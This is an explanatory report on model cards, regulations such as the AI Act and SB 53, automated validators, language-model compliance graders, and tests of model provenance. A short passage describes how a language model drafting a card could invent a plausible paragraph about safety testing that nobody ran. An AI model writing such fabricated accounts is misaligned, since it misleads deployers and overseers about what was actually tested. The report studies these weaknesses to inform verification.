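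It can be difficult to decide whether someone has modified a model or a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, fine-tuning changes the model, while adding a filter to its answers changes the system. Someone who does both would have to consider the rules for models and the rules for systems.

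### American states and federal buyers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report, which can be part of a model card, must state the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

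However, SB 53 applies only to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. The parent model in the worked example was trained with less than a hundredth of that. Even a firm that fine-tuned a frontier model wouldn't be covered unless it had used that much computation itself. In practice, "substantially modified" therefore refers to a large laboratory's updates of its own models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, placing its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

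Federal agencies can require declarations from companies further down the supply chain than the state laws cover, because they can set conditions for any company that wants to sell to them. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies buying large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. The memorandum implements an executive order that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, so agencies are collecting the cards mainly to check for bias. Still, a small firm that sells a fine-tuned model to an agency should expect to need a card that neither state's law would require.

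### What model cards contain about the AI Act

To see how developers have responded to the Act, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. The search covered about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages (notes that describe changes to files). Two people independently classified each match and agreed in 96% of cases. Most false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

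Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, and 955 of those contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some publishers stated that they complied, while others passed the responsibility on, as in "their use of this model is subject to applicable EU regulations". Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements deal more with who is responsible than with how anyone complies. A deployer can't verify a claim of compliance that cites no evidence.

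Nine model and dataset cards claimed that all or part of the Act didn't apply. One publisher argued that its model fell below the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users rarely challenged publishers. Fifteen discussions alleged a violation, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as spam in three.

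Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large compliance gap and want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a model needs documentation under the Act, but their numbers are weak evidence of a gap. Most of the three million models on the hub are small or are derivatives far below the one-third threshold, so their publishers probably have no obligations under Article 53. The search also missed cards that contain the required information without naming the Act, and documents that providers hold privately for the authorities. A better test would start from the few hundred models above 10²³ operations and look for their training summaries.

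### Who has no duty to document a fine-tuned model

Suppose that, in the running example, the laboratory released the parent model under Apache 2.0 and qualifies for the open-source exemption. It must publish a summary of the training content but does not have to publish safety results. The software firm that fine-tuned the model has no duty under the AI Act or the two state laws to describe its data, name the parent or test the refusals again. Its clearest obligation comes from the Apache licence, which requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them as changed.

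The insurer has no duty to document the model either, as long as it keeps to home and motor policies and doesn't use the model for another high-risk purpose. If customers talk to the model directly, the AI Act requires that they be told they are dealing with a machine. Data-protection and insurance law may require the insurer to keep records of how it uses the model, but those records won't cover what the software firm did.

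The insurer can still ask for the missing information in a contract, which Orrick also recommends using to divide responsibilities under the Act. It could make payment depend on receiving the exact version of the parent model, a description of the fine-tuning data, and safety scores from before and after fine-tuning. If it downloads the model for free, it has no payment to withhold and must either test the model itself or choose one with better documentation.

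## How do automated validators check a card, and what do they find?

A deployer who can't demand documents from anyone must choose among the models it finds, and hundreds may suit a job such as drafting insurance letters. A validator can check all their cards in minutes. Most validators read a card's metadata, compare the fields with a list of requirements and look for the expected sections. These checks are reliable but establish little. Some validators also judge whether the text contains useful information and whether it satisfies a law or a company's own rules, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know but leads to more mistakes. The validator then returns a score or a list of faults, or stops the deployment.

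### Metadata, schema and sections

The validator first separates the block of labelled fields from the prose below it and parses the block into fields and values that a program can use. An error as small as a missing space after a colon can make the whole block unreadable. Software that follows the older YAML rules interprets an unquoted `no`, the language code for Norwegian, as "false".

Next, the validator compares the fields with a schema, a formal description of which fields a card must have and what values each may hold. For the insurance model, part of the schema might be:

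```
license: required; one of the hub's licence identifiers
base_model: required; name of an existing repository
base_model_relation: required; finetune, adapter, merge or quantized
```

Under these rules, `license: Apache` would fail because the hub's identifier is `apache-2.0`. A card that named the wrong parent model would pass, as long as that model existed.

Developers can run such a check automatically whenever they change a model. The University of Helsinki built one for the pipelines that take models from experiment to production. It confirms that a card exists, has an intact structure and uses valid syntax. According to ITEA's *Model cards tooling* (2022), it runs on the code-hosting site GitHub, expects cards written in YAML and lets a company's product managers set their own rules. For example, an insurer could require every card to give the parent model's exact version. If the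 pipeline stops when the check fails, the check becomes a release gate, meaning that a model can't proceed until the check succeeds. The university wants every model in production to have an up-to-date card. Checking existence, structure and syntax can't ensure that a card is up to date, but a custom rule could at least compare the version on the card with the version of the model.

Most of a Hugging Face card is prose, so a validator also has to look for sections. Hugging Face's 2023 regulatory check did this for the draft AI Act. *Model Card Regulatory Check*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the app as scanning a card for headings that matched the information Article 13 of the draft required, such as a system's intended purpose and limitations. Based on that description, a card with the right headings but no text under them would pass.

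A good card can also fail because its author chose different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documentation it reviewed. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. *AI Model Cards*, a review of 90 cards from four repositories, also found that their structure was loose. A validator can accept synonyms, or it can ignore the headings and work out which passage belongs to which field. The second approach is difficult. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models at this task on 276 decisions that human annotators had agreed on. For the two models that rank passages by similarity, the top match was right less than 14% of the time, while the best language model was right 63.5% of the time.

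### Empty text and vague text

Once the validator has found a section, it can search for known placeholders such as "More Information Needed" to catch entries that were never filled in. Developers now mostly use language models to tell a vague sentence from a useful one.

The software behind *AI Transparency Atlas*, published in December 2025, scores a model's documentation against a framework whose entries are worth 100 points in total. For each entry, it searches the web and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models independently label the information in these passages "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label determines how many points the model being scored receives. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

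Suppose several modifiers filled in a model card's "Limitations" section differently. The table shows how three kinds of test would probably treat their entries.

| Text under "Limitations" | Heading exists? | Placeholder test | Language model's likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Fail | Absent |
| "More Information Needed" | Pass | Fail | Absent |
| "May produce inaccurate or biased output" | Pass | Pass | Mentioned |
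| "In 9 of 200 questions about exclusions, the model cited a policy clause that does not exist" | Pass | Pass | Detailed |
| The same sentence, invented by someone who ran no test | Pass | Pass | Detailed |

*AI Transparency Atlas* acknowledges that companies might write their documents to maximise the score, but says its graders reward specific results and methods more than a mere mention of safety. This is a reasonable defence against vague text, but not against the case in the last row of the table, because documents alone can't show whether anyone ran the test.

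The choice of weights matters as much as the grading. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, because a plain count of fields would let technical details dominate. Within those sections, however, refusals are worth only one point, compared with four for the model's architecture. "Model dependencies", the closest entry to a parent model, is also worth one. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose only two points for omitting both its parent's name and whether it still refuses harmful requests. *AI Transparency Atlas* doesn't report how often its three graders agree with human readers, so its scores are best used to find gaps that a person then confirms.

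### Legal rules

Some validators predict whether a model or system complies with a law. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) does this for the AI Act with fixed rules. It uses one card for the whole project, one for each dataset and one for each model, and recommends that whoever knows a card's subject best fill it in. In the insurance example, the software firm would describe its letters and its fine-tuned model, and the insurer would describe the system that uses them. The answers are mostly simple values such as true or false, so a program can apply if-then rules to them. For example, a rule might report a failure under Article 10 if the project is high-risk and the data card doesn't confirm that someone examined the data for bias.

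Fixed rules give the same result every time, and a user can trace a failure to a single answer. But they can't handle an answer that needs explaining, and somebody has to rewrite them when the law changes, as the AI Act did in July 2026. They also need a card from every supplier, so the insurer would get no reliable result if the software firm never filled in its part, and a firm with no duty to do that probably won't.

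*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a language model instead of fixed rules, so users can describe their system in ordinary prose. The card has 23 sections, and the 12 practitioners who tried it took 28 minutes on average to complete it. The software pairs every article of each law with every section of the card. A language model rates each pair for relevance, and the software drops pairs with little connection, such as contact details and an article on risk assessment. With five policies, including the EU AI Act, California's privacy law and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, this left 2,204 of 4,907 pairs.

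Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the remaining pairs from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation). It scored 10 to 15 pairs at a time, because larger batches made its answers shorter and less accurate. Users see the scores on a grid, with a reason for each one and suggested corrections. A full check against all five policies took less than two minutes and cost about $3. Adding a new law as long as the AI Act cost another $4.44. But Yang and colleagues' card has no section for a parent model, so a fine-tuned model could get a clean result without anyone stating which model it was built from.

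Most of the free compliance checkers that a small company would find online don't read documentation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of these checkers and examined 12 in detail. Of those 12, eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and only two analysed technical material, such as benchmark results or a model's documentation.

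Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and read the 48 resulting reports. The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but often didn't establish what role the user had or exactly what the tool had assessed. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs those answers first, because they determine whether it has any obligations. Many recommendations repeated the legal duty without explaining who should do what. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are suitable only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance. The checkers are still popular, and one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

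### How closely do language models agree with lawyers?

Testing how well a language model judges compliance requires cases that people with legal training have already judged. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) produced 120 such cases for *AIReg-Bench*. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation they prepare for the AI Act, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini invent high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and write excerpts of their documentation. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

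Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then scored the excerpts from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with three people reading each one. Ten language models did the same task with the same material. The main measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

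| Model | Weighted kappa with the experts' median | Average difference from the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.23 lower |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.07 lower |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.24 higher |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.46 higher |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.74 higher |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3-mini, was lenient, scoring 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Leniency is more dangerous than harshness in a pre-release check, because it lets through documents that a lawyer would have rejected. GPT-4o became less lenient when told to be harsh and critical, but its other results got worse.

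The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect. The researchers consider that too low for strong conclusions. One expert was habitually strict and another habitually generous, and without those two the figure would have been 0.786. In the most extreme case, three experts gave the same credit-scoring excerpt a 1, a 5 and a 5. These figures don't show that Gemini agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other, because the statistics are different and each model was compared with the median of three opinions, which smooths out individual quirks.

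Yang and colleagues found weaker agreement when the input was a card. Three licensed attorneys scored 324 pairs of card sections and legal articles, and PASTA's violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the attorneys' median. PASTA came within one point of that median on 94% of the pairs, but most pairs involved little or no violation, so a program that always gave a low score would also often have come close. PASTA tended to underrate the severe violations. Yang and colleagues describe this as caution, but a cautious validator would overrate possible violations so that a person would check them.

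These results support using a strong language model to sort documents for a lawyer to read, but not using one to approve them. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Even a stronger model would have no court rulings or finished technical standards to apply, and Marino, Hunter and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their documents to get good grades from it. Other recent tests cover related skills, such as assigning a system to one of the Act's risk levels (the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026)) and answering questions about the Act (*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026)).

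### How a completeness score works

Many validators reduce their findings to one number. A widely studied example is the AIBOM Generator from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It turns a Hugging Face page into an AI bill of materials and scores it out of 100. OWASP presents the score as a measure of how well the model is documented. The tool became part of OWASP's project on generative AI security in 2025, and *Evolving AI Transparency* (OWASP, 2025) lists a stronger completeness score among the project's aims.

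The tool sorts the fields into five categories, each with a weight, and calculates:

- Category score = (fields present ÷ fields expected) × weight
- Final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor

The penalty factor depends on which fields are missing. Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the total by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce the total by 5%. Both penalties can apply to the same model.

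Erfan and colleagues used this tool to generate their 97,940 AIBOMs, and their averages give the following sum:

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
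| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average final score was 54.31, about 95% of that total. A 5% penalty on every model would give 54.15, so it seems nearly all the models lost 5% for missing important fields and a few lost nothing.

No model scored below 46.6, even though many cards on the hub are almost empty, because the tool fills in many of the fields itself. It writes the four required fields (the file format's name and version, a serial number and the document's version) into every file it generates. It also records the model's name, web page and download location, which exist as soon as someone uploads a model. The lowest scores in the five categories were 20, 8, 14.3, 1.8 and 5 points. They add up to 49.1, and a 5% penalty reduces that to 46.6, the lowest overall score observed.

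The highest score was 68.7, so all 97,940 models fall within 22 points of each other. The average is only about a third of the way from the actual minimum to the highest score, though Erfan and colleagues call it "moderately complete".

The formula also gives equal credit to fields that differ greatly in importance, such as the model-card fields for vocabulary size and safety-risk assessment. The tool found vocabulary size for 59% of models and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. In the category for basic component information, the licence field accounts for almost all the variation and is worth nearly three points before the penalty. A modifier can raise a score faster by declaring a licence and linking to a code repository than by testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

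Many of the 269 models that tied for the highest score were quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. One likely reason is that their cards borrow from the original models' cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) observe that cards for derivatives, such as a quantized Llama model, often extend the parent's card. The score doesn't distinguish text about the derivative from text about its parent.

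The tool may have missed some information that the cards contain. It found no entry for intended use in any of the 97,940 models, although Hugging Face's template has a section on uses and *AI Transparency Atlas* found excluded uses in roughly 60% of the 100 cards it analysed. The tool probably doesn't recognise such text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method may affect their results. The 19.5% average for model-card fields is therefore better evidence of how little a program can extract from cards than of how little the cards contain. A deployer that relies on such a tool should look at the individual fields and ignore the total.

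### What surveys of model cards have found

Estimates of how many cards cover safety range from 4% to 75%:

| Survey | Cards | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 models for sentiment analysis, 2024 | Four people read each card | 4% had any information on bias, risks and limitations |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | OWASP's tool | 9.8% had a safety-risk assessment |
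| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 Hugging Face cards, 2025 | Three levels of detail | About 65% covered safety evaluation |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Apparently a keyword search | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |

The results differ partly because the studies sampled different models. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied small models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The 100 most popular accounted for over 99.99% of downloads, so most of the others had hardly any users to write a card for. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, studied the most popular models on the hub, many of them from large companies.

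The methods explain much of the rest. Kadasi and colleagues compared each card with 39 elements of Hugging Face's template, and their readers made about 78,000 judgements. Chae and colleagues searched for words associated with categories of risk, such as information security, which appeared in 288 cards. A keyword search doesn't distinguish test results from disclaimers, so the 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on the share of popular models whose cards contain useful safety information.

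Chae and colleagues' other figures depend less on interpretation. Of the models, 99.6% had some kind of card, so popular models rarely lack one. An explicit licence accompanied 85%, but only 21.2% had a use policy. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the safety keywords than cards from Alibaba's Qwen team.

*AI Transparency Atlas* analysed 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model gives its answers. Technical facts are easier to document than safety results because many are already in configuration files and training logs, while safety results exist only if someone ran the tests.

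The best-known laboratories do better, though not on every subject. When *AI Transparency Atlas* scored 50 models from large and small developers, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% of the available points, while most developers fell below 60%. The largest losses across all the models were for tests of deceptive behaviour (148 of 200 points), hallucinations (124 of 200) and child safety (116 of 200). Tests for deception may make little sense for some of the vision models in the sample, and the scoring appears to make no allowance for that.

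A link to a research paper can help a deployer shorten a long list of candidates. Erfan and colleagues found a description of technical limitations for 49% of models that declared both a paper and a dataset, compared with 7% of those that declared neither. But only 13.5% of models had a link to a paper, and a derivative's paper may well be about its parent model.

Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 cards in an older survey that is still often cited. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, quality varied widely, and sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The newer surveys had similar findings. But Liang's team published in 2024, and about 60% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot date from 2025 or 2026, so the older percentages describe a much smaller hub.

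### Cards written by language models

A modifier with an empty card and a low score can have a language model write the missing text. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that generates a card from a model's source code in less than a minute.

Toma and colleagues measured the accuracy of cards written by a language model. They gave the model the files and research papers for 48 Hugging Face models, had it write a card for each, and compared the results with cards that people had written. The generated and human-written cards were close in meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.9 out of 1. Of the 48 generated cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section each. Most errors were speculation or statements that the cited source didn't support. The research papers improved the cards most, while configuration files made little difference.

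The conditions were favourable because Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and they excluded derivatives. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on insurance letters usually publishes no paper, so the language model would have to work mostly from the files that helped least.

Zhang and colleagues tested the task on a larger scale, with 2,541 sets of documents about models and datasets. They gave the language models only the research paper and compared the output with reference cards based on the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. This is to be expected when a paper doesn't answer every question on a template, because a language model that fills in every field has to guess some of them.

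A generated card can only contain what somebody has already recorded, unless the language model makes something up. Suppose the software firm never tested its model's refusals. The language model writing the card can leave the entry blank, which doesn't improve the completeness score. It can write "Not available", which a simple validator may count as a completed field. Or it can invent a plausible paragraph about careful safety testing, which is the most misleading option and would probably get the highest mark from a grader that is also a language model.

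Language models are more useful for tidying what people have written. Toma and colleagues also had one rearrange the 48 original cards to fit a standard template. The model lost 4.5% of the facts in a typical card and put text in the wrong place in only 1.9% of sections. Rearranging cards this way would solve much of the problem of the 947 section names. A language model could also draft the entries that a model's files can support, such as its architecture and training settings, and list questions for the modifier about the rest. It should leave the safety results blank until someone has run the tests.

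## How can a deployer tell whether a card is true and belongs to the model?

A model card can be complete and still be false, because its publisher writes it and nothing ties the text to the weights. On Hugging Face, the owner can replace either the card or the weights without changing the other. A card can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that uploaders sometimes omit the parent model or enter the wrong one, and that third parties re-upload other people's models.

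A deployer can look for evidence outside the card. A digital signature can show that the files are the ones the publisher released. Statistical tests can show whether the model is related to its declared parent. An attestation, here a signed record that a platform makes while training the model, can show which data and settings the platform used.

### Hashes and signatures

A published hash lets the insurer detect a changed file, but anyone who breaks into the software firm's account and replaces the weights can also replace a hash on the card. A digital signature removes this weakness because producing a valid one requires a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

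The main signing scheme for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Two months later OpenSSF set a standard format for the signature file. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a list of file paths and hashes, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls a manifest. The publisher signs this list. A recipient's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

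*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover weights, configuration files, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and datasets. If the signature also covers README.md, which contains the card, it ties the card to the weights. The insurer then knows that whoever signed the weights also signed the card, but not whether the card is true.

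A signature is useful only if the insurer knows whose key to expect. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a pair of keys without a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity such as an email account. They can also sign with a certificate they issued themselves, but an impostor could make one with the laboratory's name on it. The insurer should get the expected certificate or identity from the publisher's website or a contract, not from the page that hosts the model.

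NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. To check a signature, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the signing format. In October 2025, the signing software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha".

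The company that signs a model isn't always the one that developed it. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA and haven't changed since signing. Meta would have to sign the files itself to give the same assurance about its own release.

A valid signature also doesn't show how a model behaves. The software firm could sign the invented insurance model, with its weakened refusals, as easily as a safer one. If the firm's training data had taught the model something harmful, the signature would only guarantee that the insurer received that same model. OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to put details such as training data sources into the signed file. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the aim as tamper-proof metadata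 records. A signed description of the data could still be false, but the signature would make it easier to prove that the firm was responsible.

Signatures on files don't help an insurer that rents access to a model over the internet, because it never receives the files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif observes that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a particular model version. The insurer can only examine the answers.

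### Testing the declared parent

Hugging Face doesn't check whether the `base_model` field names the right model. More than 60% of the models on the hub have no documented parent, according to an earlier measurement cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative's answers resemble its parent's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a statistical test based on this resemblance, which requires only the ability to send prompts. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the derivative, the declared parent and several control models, which are similar in purpose but not ancestors of the derivative. For each prompt, the tester compares only the next token each model produces. Prompts such as "To be or not to" are useless because almost any model will continue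 with "be".

The tester then calculates how often the derivative agrees with its declared parent (μ) and with each control model (μᵢ). For every control model there is a null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester tries to reject:

- Null hypothesis: μ ≤ μᵢ (the derivative agrees with the parent no more often than with this control)
- Alternative: μ > μᵢ
- Test statistic: z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T), where T is the number of prompts and p is the average of μ and μᵢ

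Suppose the insurance model agrees with its declared parent on 43% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest of ten control models on 38%. The difference has a z-score of about 3.9, so if the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100,000. With only 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a z-score of about 1.2 and a probability of 11%, which is too high to reject the hypothesis that the true rates are equal.

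Ten comparisons give ten chances of a fluke, so the tester applies a stricter limit than the usual 5%. The smallest of the ten probabilities must be at most 0.5% (5% divided by ten), the next smallest at most 5% divided by nine, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The tester concludes that the two models are related only if all ten pass. All ten pass in the example, because even the closest control gives a probability far below 0.5%.

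Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Their tester had to find the parent among many candidates, which is harder than the insurer's task. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents the tester named were correct (precision), and the tester found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derivatives (recall). When the tester had a single suspected parent to check, as the insurer does, precision was close to 100% and recall stayed about the same. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the card names a real relative, but a negative result is much weaker evidence against it, because the test misses 10% to 20% of real derivatives.

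The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Two unrelated models can also agree because they learned from similar data, and more prompts make such similarities easier to detect. On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The choice of control models affects precision much more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models. An insurer should include other customer-service models among its controls. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test against modifiers who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

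A model may have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that every candidate is equally distant from the model under test. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. In trials with 50 candidates, including two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The method uses 100,000 prompts by default, but each is a simple sentence that needs only a very short answer.

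### Comparing the weights

An insurer that has the model's files can compare the weights directly with those of known models. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, does this by sampling fixed positions in the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes.

One of the tool's measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this with three other measures into a probability. It reports a match at 90% or above and an inconclusive result between 50% and 90%. It flags a card as inconsistent only if the card names a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim.

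The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the model's developers had documented it elsewhere, and it gave no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. These samples are small, and a tool that missed 20% of true parents would still identify all 13 about once in 18 attempts.

The benchmark also left out wrong parents from the right family, because they are related to the model. When two candidates from one family score almost the same, the tool reports a tie, as it would for a fine-tuned model that matched both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B. So the published accuracy doesn't show whether the tool can tell if a model was derived from a laboratory's instruct model or from the same laboratory's model without instruction training. The insurer needs to know which of the two its model came from before it can judge the model's refusals.

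For merged models, the tool can estimate how much each parent contributed. The recipe for Monarch-7B gives its three parents weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to list the possible parents, and an incomplete list produces misleading proportions.

Comparing weights can't reveal a model that only supplied training examples, because none of its weights end up in the new model. For example, the DeepSeek models mentioned earlier would match the models from other developers that DeepSeek started with, but not the DeepSeek model that supplied the examples. A determined person can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats three of the tool's four measures.

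Similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. Release dates often do, but Ogawa and colleagues found a way to infer the order from the models themselves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and later derivatives inherit that rise. If one model shows the rise for one set of examples, and another shows it for both that set and a second set, the first model is probably the ancestor. The researchers built 25 small family trees from three original models. Given the actual training examples, their method chose the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among seven models. The method assumes that the tester knows every fine-tuning task and has every model in the tree, which is rarely true for an insurer.

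### Cases of missing and disputed origins

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pressed Cursor to explain them. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed starting from Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the total computation came from the parent model and the rest from Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used three times as much computation as Moonshot. That is nine times the European Commission's threshold for becoming a provider, which is one third of the parent's computation. Even after a modification that large, a model's output can still show traces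 of its parent.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended without a clear answer. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of how widely the weights in each layer vary. The pattern in Huawei's model had a correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated pairs of models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had built on Alibaba's model, and the analysis disappeared from its public repository. Bin Adil and Aamir, who recount the case, say that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. They also describe a clearer case from June 2024, in which investigators showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

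In all three cases, the correction depended on outsiders who happened to check. A customer relying on the developer's account would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Some models have no stated origin. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Its unnamed provider kept every prompt. An insurer that sent it customers' letters could compare its answers with those of known models, but even a clear match wouldn't show who was receiving the letters.

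### Recording the training run

Signatures and lineage tests examine a finished model, so they can't show which letters the software firm trained it on. To establish that, somebody other than the firm has to observe the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that does this and produces an AI bill of materials for each run. It works as follows:

1. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform runs its own approved training program and doesn't accept the developer's code, which could falsify the record.
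2. A worker machine downloads the files and trains the model inside an isolated software environment, a container, while the platform records the settings and details of that environment.
3. When training ends, the worker computes a hash of each file that went in and each file that came out, including the dataset, the trained model, the metrics and the logs.
4. The worker lists these hashes in a file that follows in-toto, a standard for recording the steps of a software supply chain, and signs it with the platform's private key.
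5. The worker generates the AIBOM, which refers to the in-toto file, signs it with the same key and stores everything.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures. A verifier can also upload a single file, such as the weights, to check its hash against the record, or ask the platform to check every stored file. If the checks succeed, the verifier learns that this model came from a run that used this exact dataset, starting model and configuration, so the developer can't later substitute a different dataset in the documentation.

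The verifier doesn't learn whether the data was good, because the platform checks only that a dataset has a valid structure. Poisoned or biased data in the right format will pass. The record also covers only one training run, so the platform can confirm which parent file the developer uploaded but not how somebody else made it. Linking the records of successive runs into a full lineage remains future work.

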